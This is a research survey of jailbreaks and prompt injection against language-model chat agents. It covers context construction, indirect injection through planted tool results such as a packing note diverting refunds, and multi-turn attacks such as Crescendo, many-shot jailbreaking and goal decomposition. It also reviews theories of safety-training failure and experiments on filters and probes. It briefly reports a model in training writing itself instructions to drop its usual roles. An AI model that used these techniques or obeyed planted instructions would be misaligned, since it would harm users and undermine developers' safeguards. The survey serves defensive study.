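# Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection, from Single Messages to Long Conversations with AI Agents

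## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are, and what a conversation adds

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should follow the text it has received. The attacker writes ordinary language that the model acts on, and needs no stolen password or bug in the code. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's.

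Most early research on jailbreaks and prompt injections dealt with single messages, where researchers judged a model's one reply to one input. People now use the same models as chat agents, which hold long conversations and may also call tools, read outside content such as web pages and emails, and keep memories between sessions. Whether a finding about single messages "transfers" to chat agents, meaning that it still holds for them, depends first on how a conversation changes the model's input.

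### How a chat agent builds its context

A language model by itself retains nothing between replies. Before each reply, the surrounding software assembles one long text, called the context, and the model processes all of it again. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a financial assistant whose context holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's earlier question about a company's income, the assistant's earlier answer, the new question, and some documents that a search has just fetched. If the model's output is a request to run a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. One question from the user can therefore lead to several passes over a growing text.

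Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that take several turns, write the conversational part of this as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the model, q_t the message that the user sends at turn t, r_t the reply, and H_{t−1} the history, meaning every earlier message together with its reply. Each reply lengthens the history by one pair: H_t = H_{t−1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}. At the third turn the model therefore receives q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2 and q_3. For a chat agent the history has to take in tool results and retrieved memories as well.

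A single-turn attack consists of one message and is judged on the reply to it. This is the case t = 1, where the history H is empty. Testing it reveals little about how the model will respond to the same message when H is long. From the second turn on, the input also includes the model's own earlier output. A user of an ordinary chat window cannot write the model's first reply, r_1, but can choose q_1 to elicit an r_1 that will be useful later.

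Long tasks complicate the formula. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes compaction, in which an agent that is running out of room in its context summarises everything so far and continues from the summary. H_{t−1} is then a summary that the model wrote, and it can include things that never happened. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model in training finished summarising its work on a programming task and added a paragraph of instructions to itself, declaring itself free of the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour afterwards, and a later summary dropped the passage.

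*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's context as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. To help the model tell their words from a stranger's, developers divide the stream with role tags, which label a passage as system prompt, user message, model output or tool result. The roles carry different authority. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat a tool result as information, not as an instruction. OpenAI's "chain of command" gives every policy and instruction an authority level and tells the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

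A model learns this ranking in training, but nothing in the program enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate handling for data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token.

### From a translation trick to planted web pages

According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated included an instruction to write something else. Adding a warning to the developer's instructions did not help. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison gave the problem its lasting name, "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison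 (2022) explained that developers were building products by joining a user's text to their own prewritten instructions, and that the user's text could override those instructions. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

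Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a username. Programmers prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a fix that may never come, and prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

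Jailbreaking developed at the same time, among a much larger public. Du, Mo and colleagues, in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, date the first big wave to the period after the release of GPT-3.5 and attribute it largely to the number of people using the model. ChatGPT users found they could get around its restrictions by describing a hypothetical scene in which the bot had none, or by asking it to simulate an unrestricted developer mode.

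In both strands the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observed that once a model retrieves web pages or emails, anyone who can write a page or send an email can put text into its context. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions there that the user couldn't see. An attacker can also promote a poisoned page in search results, place text in a public code repository, or trick a user into copying a passage that contains the instructions. In some injections, a short text directs the model to fetch a longer one.

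By March 2024 many people were using "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as synonyms, and Willison (2024) objected. His full argument is in *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts (Willison, 2025). On this account, jailbreaking subverts safety measures built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application and works only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreak most often ends in an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an attacker who uses prompt injection can do whatever the application can do, such as forward somebody's private email. This ranking of the risks fits a chat model that only writes text, but a user who jailbreaks an agent with tools can also make it take actions.

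Willison concedes that the categories overlap. Many products state their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides those rules has performed both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. NIST calls this direct prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt. OpenAI treats requests for forbidden content and injected text as having the same root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. When comparing experiments, who the attacker is, how long the attack lasts and what harm it does matter more than the label.

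### One refund agent, attacked in different ways

Suppose an online marketplace runs a refund agent. Under its system prompt, the agent may issue refunds within thirty days of delivery and must send later cases to a human clerk. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund, and save notes about a customer for their next visit.

A customer whose parcel arrived three months ago sends a single message, claiming to be a manager who is testing the system and needs a refund to go through. The attacker is the user, and a model or filter that examines the message has all the evidence of the attack.

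Another customer, whose claim is just as late, makes the request over six turns. The customer asks how the thirty-day rule works, and then whether a slow courier ever justifies an exception. The agent replies that delays are frustrating and that clerks sometimes make exceptions. The customer builds on that remark by describing a slow delivery, asks the agent to summarise the case for leniency, and finally tells it to go ahead. This is a multi-turn attack, one spread over several messages. The final message is harmless by itself and gets its meaning from H_{t−1}, which includes the agent's own summary of the case for leniency.

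In the third case, the customer is honest and the claim is valid. The attacker is the seller, who wrote in the order's packing notes that refunds for this order go to a different account. When the customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, and the note enters the context as a tool result. The seller can't issue refunds, but the agent can, and if it obeys the note, the customer loses the money. NIST notes that in indirect injection generally, a third party mounts the attack and the primary user is often the one harmed.

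The planted note can outlast the conversation. If the agent saves the false account number in its notes on the customer, it can retrieve the number the following month, in a session where nobody is attacking it. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, when ChatGPT plugins could already store a conversation along with the documents retrieved during it. A long-horizon attack is an attack on an agent that is spread over many messages, tool results or sessions.

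The harm may be in what the agent writes or in what it does. If the agent only writes that a customer who asked too late deserves a refund, someone has to read the reply and decide whether it broke a rule. If it calls the refund tool, the account records show that money moved. The reply and the action may not match. An agent might apologise and decline after issuing the refund, or promise a refund that it never issues. A test that checks only the replies would misjudge both cases.

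Some attacks are hard to classify by length, because the number of messages can differ from the amount of apparent conversation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe many-shot jailbreaking as an attack that inserts more than a hundred invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests. All of them can arrive in one message. Du and colleagues falsify the dialogue history itself. They first ask the target model a series of questions, then use a program to rewrite both the questions and the model's answers. In both attacks, the decisive request follows a record of compliance that is at least partly invented.

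### The main kinds of attack

Role-play is the oldest and most familiar technique. The attacker asks the model to adopt a character or enter a fiction in which the usual restrictions do not apply. The refund case is similar, except that the attacker plays the character, a supposed manager.

Disguised wording changes how a request is written but not what is being requested. NIST lists encodings and simple ciphers, swapped synonyms, words broken into pieces, and translation into less common languages. A disguise works only if the model can understand the disguised request and the model's safety training did not cover that disguise, so a more capable model may be vulnerable to disguises that a weaker one fails to decode.

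In an automated search, a program looks for a prompt that works. One family of methods optimises a string of characters to append to a forbidden request, scoring candidates by whether they push the model to begin its reply by agreeing. Most of these methods need access to the model's internal parameters, although strings found on an openly released model sometimes work on closed ones. Another family only requires sending the model messages. One language model writes attacks, the target answers, and a third model scores the answers and returns the scores to the first. Companies use such loops for red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A search may take hundreds of tries and still produce a single-turn attack, because each try starts with an empty history.

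Gradual escalation depends on a conversation. The best-known form is Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in April 2024. The attacker opens with an innocuous question on a related topic and moves towards the goal in small steps, each of which refers to something the model has just written. The researchers liken it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They attribute its effect on language models to the models' tendency to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. Crescendo's messages contain no recognisably malicious content, whereas one-shot jailbreaks usually do, so a filter can learn to catch those once somebody has found the attack. When the model declined a step in their manual tests, the researchers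 usually edited the question and sent it again, which also removed the refusal from the history.

Crescendo relies on an adaptive attacker, who chooses each move after seeing the target's last response or its defences. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such methods from those in which the attacker plans every message in advance and sends them regardless of the replies. This difference affects how well an experiment can isolate the effect of a conversation. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, point out that Crescendo does not fit naturally into a single message, so a high success rate cannot by itself show how much spreading the attack over several messages contributed. They chose an attack whose content they could send either in one message or split across several.

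Decomposition splits a forbidden goal into steps that each look harmless. Unlike in escalation, the steps need not grow bolder. A customer might ask the refund agent to change a delivery date in one conversation and to process a routine refund in another, and neither request would appear to break a rule. Early studies split requests within a single message, but the method can achieve more with an agent, which can carry out the steps as well as describe them.

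### Refusal training, filters and the attack success rate

Developers use two main defenses. One is refusal training, in which the developer, before release, shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it is likely to refuse that kind of request. This tends to work well on plain requests and less well on the attacks above, and researchers have competing theories about why.

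Message filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that inspect the main model's input or output and can stop the exchange. The model and the filter can respond differently to the same attack. In two of the ten tasks that Russinovich and colleagues tried by hand on Google's Gemini Pro, the model produced the forbidden text and an output filter then intervened. NIST warns that filters may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard.

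Developers can choose how much of a conversation a filter sees. NeMo Guardrails, a filtering tool, assesses each user message in isolation by default. Gibbs and colleagues tested it that way and also with access to the whole conversation. When the tool sees only one message at a time, it has no reason to flag the refund customer's last message, which is an instruction to go ahead. A filter that reads the whole conversation has more evidence, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. To measure false alarms, Gibbs and colleagues included 1,200 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, including a question about preventing domestic abuse.

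The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals or of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model. The choice between counting goals and counting attempts matters a good deal. If a tester tries five times for each of ten refunds that the rules forbid, and the agent grants four of them once each, the ASR is 40 percent by goals and 8 percent by attempts. Zhang and colleagues count by goals, reporting the percentage of harmful behaviours for which the model produces a response that the judge counts as successful.

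Attack success rates are harder to interpret for conversations, since the judge may score only the latest reply or the whole history. When the attacker splits a harmful goal into smaller requests, this choice can decide the result, because the harm may not appear in any single reply. The rate also depends on the attack budget, which is how many turns, retries, restarts and strategies the attacker is allowed. If a single-turn test allows one try and a multi-turn test allows unlimited restarts, a gap between their success rates could come from the conversation or from the extra attempts.

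## Theories of why safety training fails, in one message and over many

Researchers have four main explanations for why a model that refuses a plain harmful request may grant the same request in another form: conflicts and gaps in training, the influence of accumulated text, the splitting of a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts, and confusion about who wrote which part of the context. The explanations are compatible, and one attack can exploit several weaknesses at once, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when an attack moves from a single message to a conversation. None of them is settled, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for such failures as still insufficiently understood.

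### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a prominent explanation based on how developers train chat models. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast and varied collection. It then learns to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues argue that this training leaves two weaknesses, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

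Objectives compete when an attacker words a request so that refusing it would go against the model's other training. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Instruction training favours obeying because the phrase looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely because enthusiastic openings rarely precede refusals in the pretraining text. In a test on 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with about seven under this attack, but with only two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Telling the model to avoid the usual words of refusal worked on eight, and reversing those instructions worked on none.

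Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training, because pretraining covers many kinds of text that the examples of requests to refuse do not. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 each complied with about a third of them. The older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only one, mostly because it could not decode the text. The researchers therefore doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

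Patching one kind of attack did not protect against the rest. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the test, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. The researchers labelled the replies by hand. They couldn't inspect how either company's model was trained, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. They also did not let the attacker alter the message history, and they left open how well attacks over several rounds work.

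If a model's training goals conflict, the same flaw should appear whether the attacker sends one message or many. A conversation only adds another way to exploit it. The refund agent's own remark that clerks sometimes make exceptions can have the same effect as the enthusiastic opening, because a flat refusal fits badly after it.

If mismatched generalisation is the cause, whether safety training carries over to long conversations depends on what the developer trained on. If most of the examples of refusal were short exchanges, a long conversation is an unfamiliar input, and a model might refuse a request in the first message but grant it in the tenth. Training on long conversations should then narrow the gap. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can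 succeed together because the combination is less like its training examples. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when their strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 94 percent of the requests to GPT-4. In a conversation, an attacker can spread the techniques over several messages instead of putting them all in one suspicious message.

### The pull of accumulated text

A model adapts to its context. If someone shows it ten questions with rhyming answers, it will probably rhyme the eleventh. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem about safety. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

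P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the unprompted model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋. Safety training makes α small. But if the context fills up with sentences that are more probable under P₋ than under P₊, the weights shift towards P₋, much as someone who reads one rude sentence after another becomes more confident that the author is rude.

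The theorem rests on three assumptions. The weight α must be greater than zero, so that training has made the bad behaviour rare without removing it. The ill-behaved component must score no better than some negative number γ, on a scale from −1 to +1, whatever the prompt. And the two components must remain distinguishable. If P₋ writes the text, each new sentence must on average be likelier under P₋ than under P₊, by a margin of more than β in the logarithm of the probabilities. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

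(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The bound follows from adding up evidence. Each sentence from P₋ adds about β to the log-odds in favour of P₋, which start near log α. The two components therefore become equally likely after roughly (log 1/α)/β sentences. The remaining terms in the bound provide the proof's margin of safety.

From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. If further training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the bound would rise to only 3.8 sentences, because it depends on the logarithm of α.

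The researchers couldn't extract the components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to express bad attitudes, used it in place of P₋, and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat version. Fitting the early part of the curve gave a value of about three sentences for (log 1/α)/β, close to the length at which the chat model's behaviour turned. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are quite different from giving dangerous instructions. The prompts also consisted of openly bad sentences, which a filter could catch.

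Wolf and colleagues' guarantee requires more hostile text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's replies also enter the context. If the model begins by refusing, its refusal is evidence for P₊. Each reply of |a| sentences adds (β′/β) × |a| sentences to the total the user must write, plus smaller terms for random variation, where β′ is an upper limit on the same margin that β bounds from below. The researchers estimate β′/β at 1.5 to 3, so after a four-sentence refusal the guarantee would require six to twelve more sentences from the attacker. This much text is enough for the proof, under further assumptions about how similar the components are, but a real attack may need less.

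Crescendo avoids this problem because its opening questions give the model nothing to refuse and because Russinovich and colleagues removed any refusals from the history. On Wolf's account, a conversation can make an attack harder or easier, depending largely on what the model says in its replies.

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker invents earlier exchanges, including the model's replies, and puts them all in a single query, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's real replies. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of invented exchanges from a handful to hundreds. Claude 2.0 did not give harmful answers after five exchanges but did so consistently after 256. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 exchanges were enough to produce malevolent answers from every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

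The effect grew in a regular way. With n invented exchanges, the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply followed

−E[log P(harmful reply | n)] = Cn^(−a) + K

where C, a and K are constants fitted to each model and task. The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. Such a relation is called a power law. To take invented values, suppose K is zero, a is one half and the left side equals 4 at ten exchanges, which is a probability of about 2 percent. Forty exchanges would halve it to 2, or about 14 percent, and 160 would halve it again to 1, or about 37 percent. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of relation in Llama 3.1 8B.

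Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks too, including trivia questions. This suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples in its context, which developers want to keep. Further safety training made a harmful reply less likely at the start but left the exponent a roughly unchanged, so adding examples still made such a reply more likely, even when the training included many-shot attacks of up to ten exchanges. A written warning placed around the incoming prompt was more effective, cutting the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 61 to 2 percent, though the researchers had not measured how it affected ordinary use. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that the company had put mitigations in place, so the success rates describe the models and defences of that time.

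The experiments support the general direction of Wolf's theory more than its exact form. In the basic theorem, every hostile sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence, whereas under a power law each example adds less than the one before. Wolf and colleagues also describe a relaxed version in which the evidence per sentence shrinks.

If accumulated text drives the failure, a single long message should work about as well as a conversation made of the same words, and tests with short messages should overstate a model's safety against both. This fits one of Anil's checks, in which relabelling or even swapping the speakers in the invented dialogue changed the starting level but hardly changed the exponent.

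### Harm that no single message contains

The explanations so far concern a model that should have refused and did not. Sometimes there is nothing to refuse. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function that receives one string of text and either passes it, if it belongs to a set P of permitted strings, or replaces it with a permitted one. They then consider a forbidden text w that someone can assemble from permitted parts:

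w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

The e's are the parts and S is the plan for putting them together. A malicious program, for instance, may consist of functions that are each common in ordinary software. If the attacker requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter can classify every string correctly and still fail to block w, because no conversation contains S or more than one part. The researchers note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in a novel in which several robots each perform an innocent act and together poison a man.

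The paper also describes practical limits to this argument. The attacker has to know S and which parts to request. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has in a sense supplied the parts of every forbidden text, but this helps only someone who already knows the text. An agent with tools may make the attack easier, since a tool can put the parts together even if the user doesn't know how.

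In a later paper some of the same researchers measured how much an attacker can learn this way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had a small attacking model break a forbidden question into innocuous ones, put them to a larger model behind a filter, and combine the answers. The questions were multiple-choice items on hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter flagged when someone asked them directly. Instead of checking whether any reply was forbidden, the researchers compared the attacking model's belief in the correct answer before and after. They defined the leakage as

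p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

so that a rise from 10 to 90 percent counts for about 2.0, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent for only 0.02.

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR, an automated jailbreak that rewrites its prompt after each failure. With Mistral-7B as the attacking model, average leakage on biology was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. On chemistry the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. With Llama-8B as the attacker, decomposition clearly leaked more in both subjects. It also set off the filter less often, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, while PAIR's averages ranged from 0.13 to 2.07. The choice of questions favoured decomposition somewhat, because PAIR had to get a clear answer to a question the filter already treated as forbidden.

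On this explanation, a low success rate in single-message tests is almost no evidence that a model is safe against a divided goal. The model could refuse every forbidden request and still supply all the parts. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that, in conversations, many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one turn. A filter that reads the whole conversation should help if all the parts are there. But in the leakage experiment each question was self-contained and the attacking model kept the record of what it had learned, so an attacker could spread the questions over separate conversations or accounts. Limiting the total leakage also affects honest users, who need the same facts. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) prove that any mechanism that guarantees such a limit must make the model somewhat less useful.

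### Confusion about who wrote what

Prompt injection needs a separate explanation, because the model may be following an instruction, as its training rewards, but from the wrong source. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a measure of how well a model distinguishes text it should act on from text it should only process. None of the nine models in the study had a dedicated mechanism for this. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not separate them reliably. Rewording the prompts, optimising them automatically and fine-tuning the models also failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

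*ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the model itself. An ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data, such as a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so the two kinds of text differ from the first step of processing. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training, and developers can add it to an existing model without repeating pretraining. However, the surrounding software must identify which text is data.

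If this confusion is the main weakness, the number of turns should matter less than the source and appearance of the text. A model that resists a user's attempts to override its system prompt may still obey an instruction planted in a delivery record, so results from chat need not carry over to tool use. A planted instruction can also succeed in the first document an agent reads, without any prior conversation. Long tasks increase the danger mostly by bringing in more documents and making it harder to tell where text came from. For example, when an agent summarises a web page in its own notes, it later reads the page's content as text it wrote itself.

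### Gradual escalation seen from inside a model

Researchers cannot tell from a reply alone which of these explanations applies. If the model is openly released, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had reported that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8 percent. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded in 54.2 percent of attempts on the hardened model, against 64.2 percent on the original. The attacker could take up to ten turns and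 backtrack up to ten times, and these extra tries may explain part of the difference from the single-turn figure.

The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. On held-out data, the probe told the two apart with more than 99 percent accuracy, but the data seems to have been split by token, so tokens from the same reply could have been in both the training and test data.

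The researchers then applied the probe to the final, harmful reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept the reply fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received. The probe generally classed a larger share of the reply as harmful when the context contained only the last exchange. The share tended to fall as they restored earlier turns, in most cases sharply with the first one. It rose again when they replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the goal.

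In another version, Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the entire history, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The probe gave nearly identical results, and the attack generally still worked. This fits the accumulated-text explanation, which holds that content matters and format does not. It also suggests that the models gave no special weight to text labelled as their own, although Russinovich and colleagues had supposed they would. In some of the five conversations, hiding the content of the model's replies from it made the final reply register as more harmful on the probe. In the others, hiding it made little difference, and the user's questions seem to have been enough.

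The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure what the probe detects. It was trained on single-turn examples, and the Crescendo conversations differ from those in length, style and topic as well as in apparent harm. A low reading might mean that the model treats the reply as benign, or only that the activations are unlike those in the probe's training set. The researchers also didn't alter the "harmful" signal directly to see whether the model would then refuse. The experiment shows that the history changes the model's internal state as the attack progresses, but not that this change causes the model to comply.

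### Drift away from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model trained on human writing can produce many characters, and that later training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they generated 1,200 answers and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how assistant-like its current state is.

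To see how this position changes in conversation, the researchers had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted away when the simulated user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI, even though none of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak.

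The model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, and the drift did not simply build up with the number of turns. The content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it shapes what the user writes next.

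Lu and colleagues also tested whether the position predicts harmful replies. They opened conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The role itself also matters, since the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

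A correlation of this kind could arise because certain roles both move the activations and invite bad answers, without the one causing the other. The researchers therefore changed the activations directly. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time on the unmodified models, and pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced the harmful replies significantly. In a milder intervention, called activation capping, they changed the activations only when the position fell below a floor:

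h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the floor. When the position is above the floor, the last term is zero and the activations don't change. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same tests, so the benefit on new attacks may be smaller.

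This is stronger evidence of a cause than a probe can give, but it applies only to attacks that change the model's persona. In a decomposition attack, the model can answer a series of innocuous questions without leaving its assistant persona. The three models are also much less capable than frontier models, and they ran without the extended reasoning that many current systems use.

In one case study, the effect of a single-message jailbreak partly wore off as the conversation continued. Lu and colleagues first assigned Qwen the role of a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. They then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and its position moved back towards the assistant end. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. This suggests that accumulated text is not the whole explanation, because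 the harmful answers already in the history should otherwise have made another one likely.

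## Experiments that compare the same request in one message and in several

Splitting an attack into several messages should matter little if models comply because of the accumulated text, but it could make the attack more successful if they comply because of a gap in safety training. To test this, a researcher would compare the two formats using the same wording, target model, number of tries and judge. In practice, something else usually changes along with the format, which accounts for much of the disagreement between published results.

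### One attack, sent whole or in pieces

Gibbs and colleagues came close to a matched comparison in 2024. Their attack replaces the words that reveal a harmful request with harmless ones and gives the model a key for decoding them. The single-turn version puts the key and the disguised request in one message. The multi-turn version gives the key in pieces and then the request, so the main difference is that the model replies between messages. The researchers tried 382 such prompts in both formats, spread over eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the replies by hand.

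The single-turn versions succeeded 21.0 percent of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1 percent. These averages are close, but the two formats often succeeded with different prompts. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7 percent worked only as a conversation and 8.3 percent only as a single message. Testing that model with single messages alone would have missed about two in five of the prompts that worked. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, a third of the prompts that worked did so only as a single message, and none worked only as a conversation.

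The researchers ran each prompt once per format, so some of the mismatch is due to chance. If every prompt worked half the time in either format, the two runs would disagree for half the prompts, and two-thirds of the prompts that succeeded at all would succeed in only one format. A lopsided mismatch is better evidence of a real difference than a large one, since chance alone should produce mismatches in both directions equally often. However, the Opus percentages match 5 prompts that succeeded only in one format and 1 that succeeded only in the other, out of 12 successful prompts, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because several models show a clear asymmetry.

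Some models also had trouble following the divided version. GPT-4 understood 77 percent of the single messages but only 59 percent of the conversations, and a model that has lost track of the key cannot comply with the request. Among the attempts that the models understood, the success rates rose to 28.7 percent for single messages and 36.1 percent for conversations, although these two groups no longer contain exactly the same prompts. Most of that gap came from prompts that also told the model to write its answer in a simple cipher, which succeeded 38.6 percent of the time as single messages and 54.1 percent as conversations. Without the second cipher, the rates were 22.9 and 26.7 percent. Splitting the request seems to have helped most when it was already far from ordinary text, which fits the idea that combined techniques take a model further from its safety training.

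The format also affected how well filters detected attacks. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 50 percent of the single-message attacks. It missed 45.5 percent of the divided attacks when it read each message in isolation, and 62.2 percent when it could read the whole conversation. Running on GPT-4, it missed 51.8 percent of the single-message attacks and none of the divided ones. But this version also flagged 96.1 percent of harmless conversations built the same way as the divided attacks, so it barely distinguished between the two.

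A simpler filter that the researchers wrote themselves did better. With GPT-4, it missed none of the divided attacks and 14.1 percent of the single-message attacks. It also flagged 2.1 percent of the entirely harmless conversations and 35.7 percent of the harmless conversations that contained alarming words. Its advantage on divided attacks may come partly from the scoring rule, which counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any of its messages. Under that rule, a filter that flagged 5 percent of messages at random would stop about 40 percent of ten-message conversations. Even so, the result supports the researchers' main conclusion that protection against one format does not guarantee protection against the other.

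### Human conversations condensed into one message

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 conversations in which human red-teamers had gotten a model to break its rules, and condensed the attacker's side of each into a single message using three mechanical methods, together called M2S. The condensed messages averaged 1,096 tokens, while the original conversations, including the model's replies, averaged 2,732.

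The paper's abstract reports success rates of 70.6 to 95.9 percent for the condensed attacks, as much as 17.5 percentage points above the originals. Those figures give the condensed version three chances, because an attack counts as a success if any of the three methods works. The original conversation got one. The individual methods did less well:

| Target model | Original conversation | Each condensing method alone | Best of the three |
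|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

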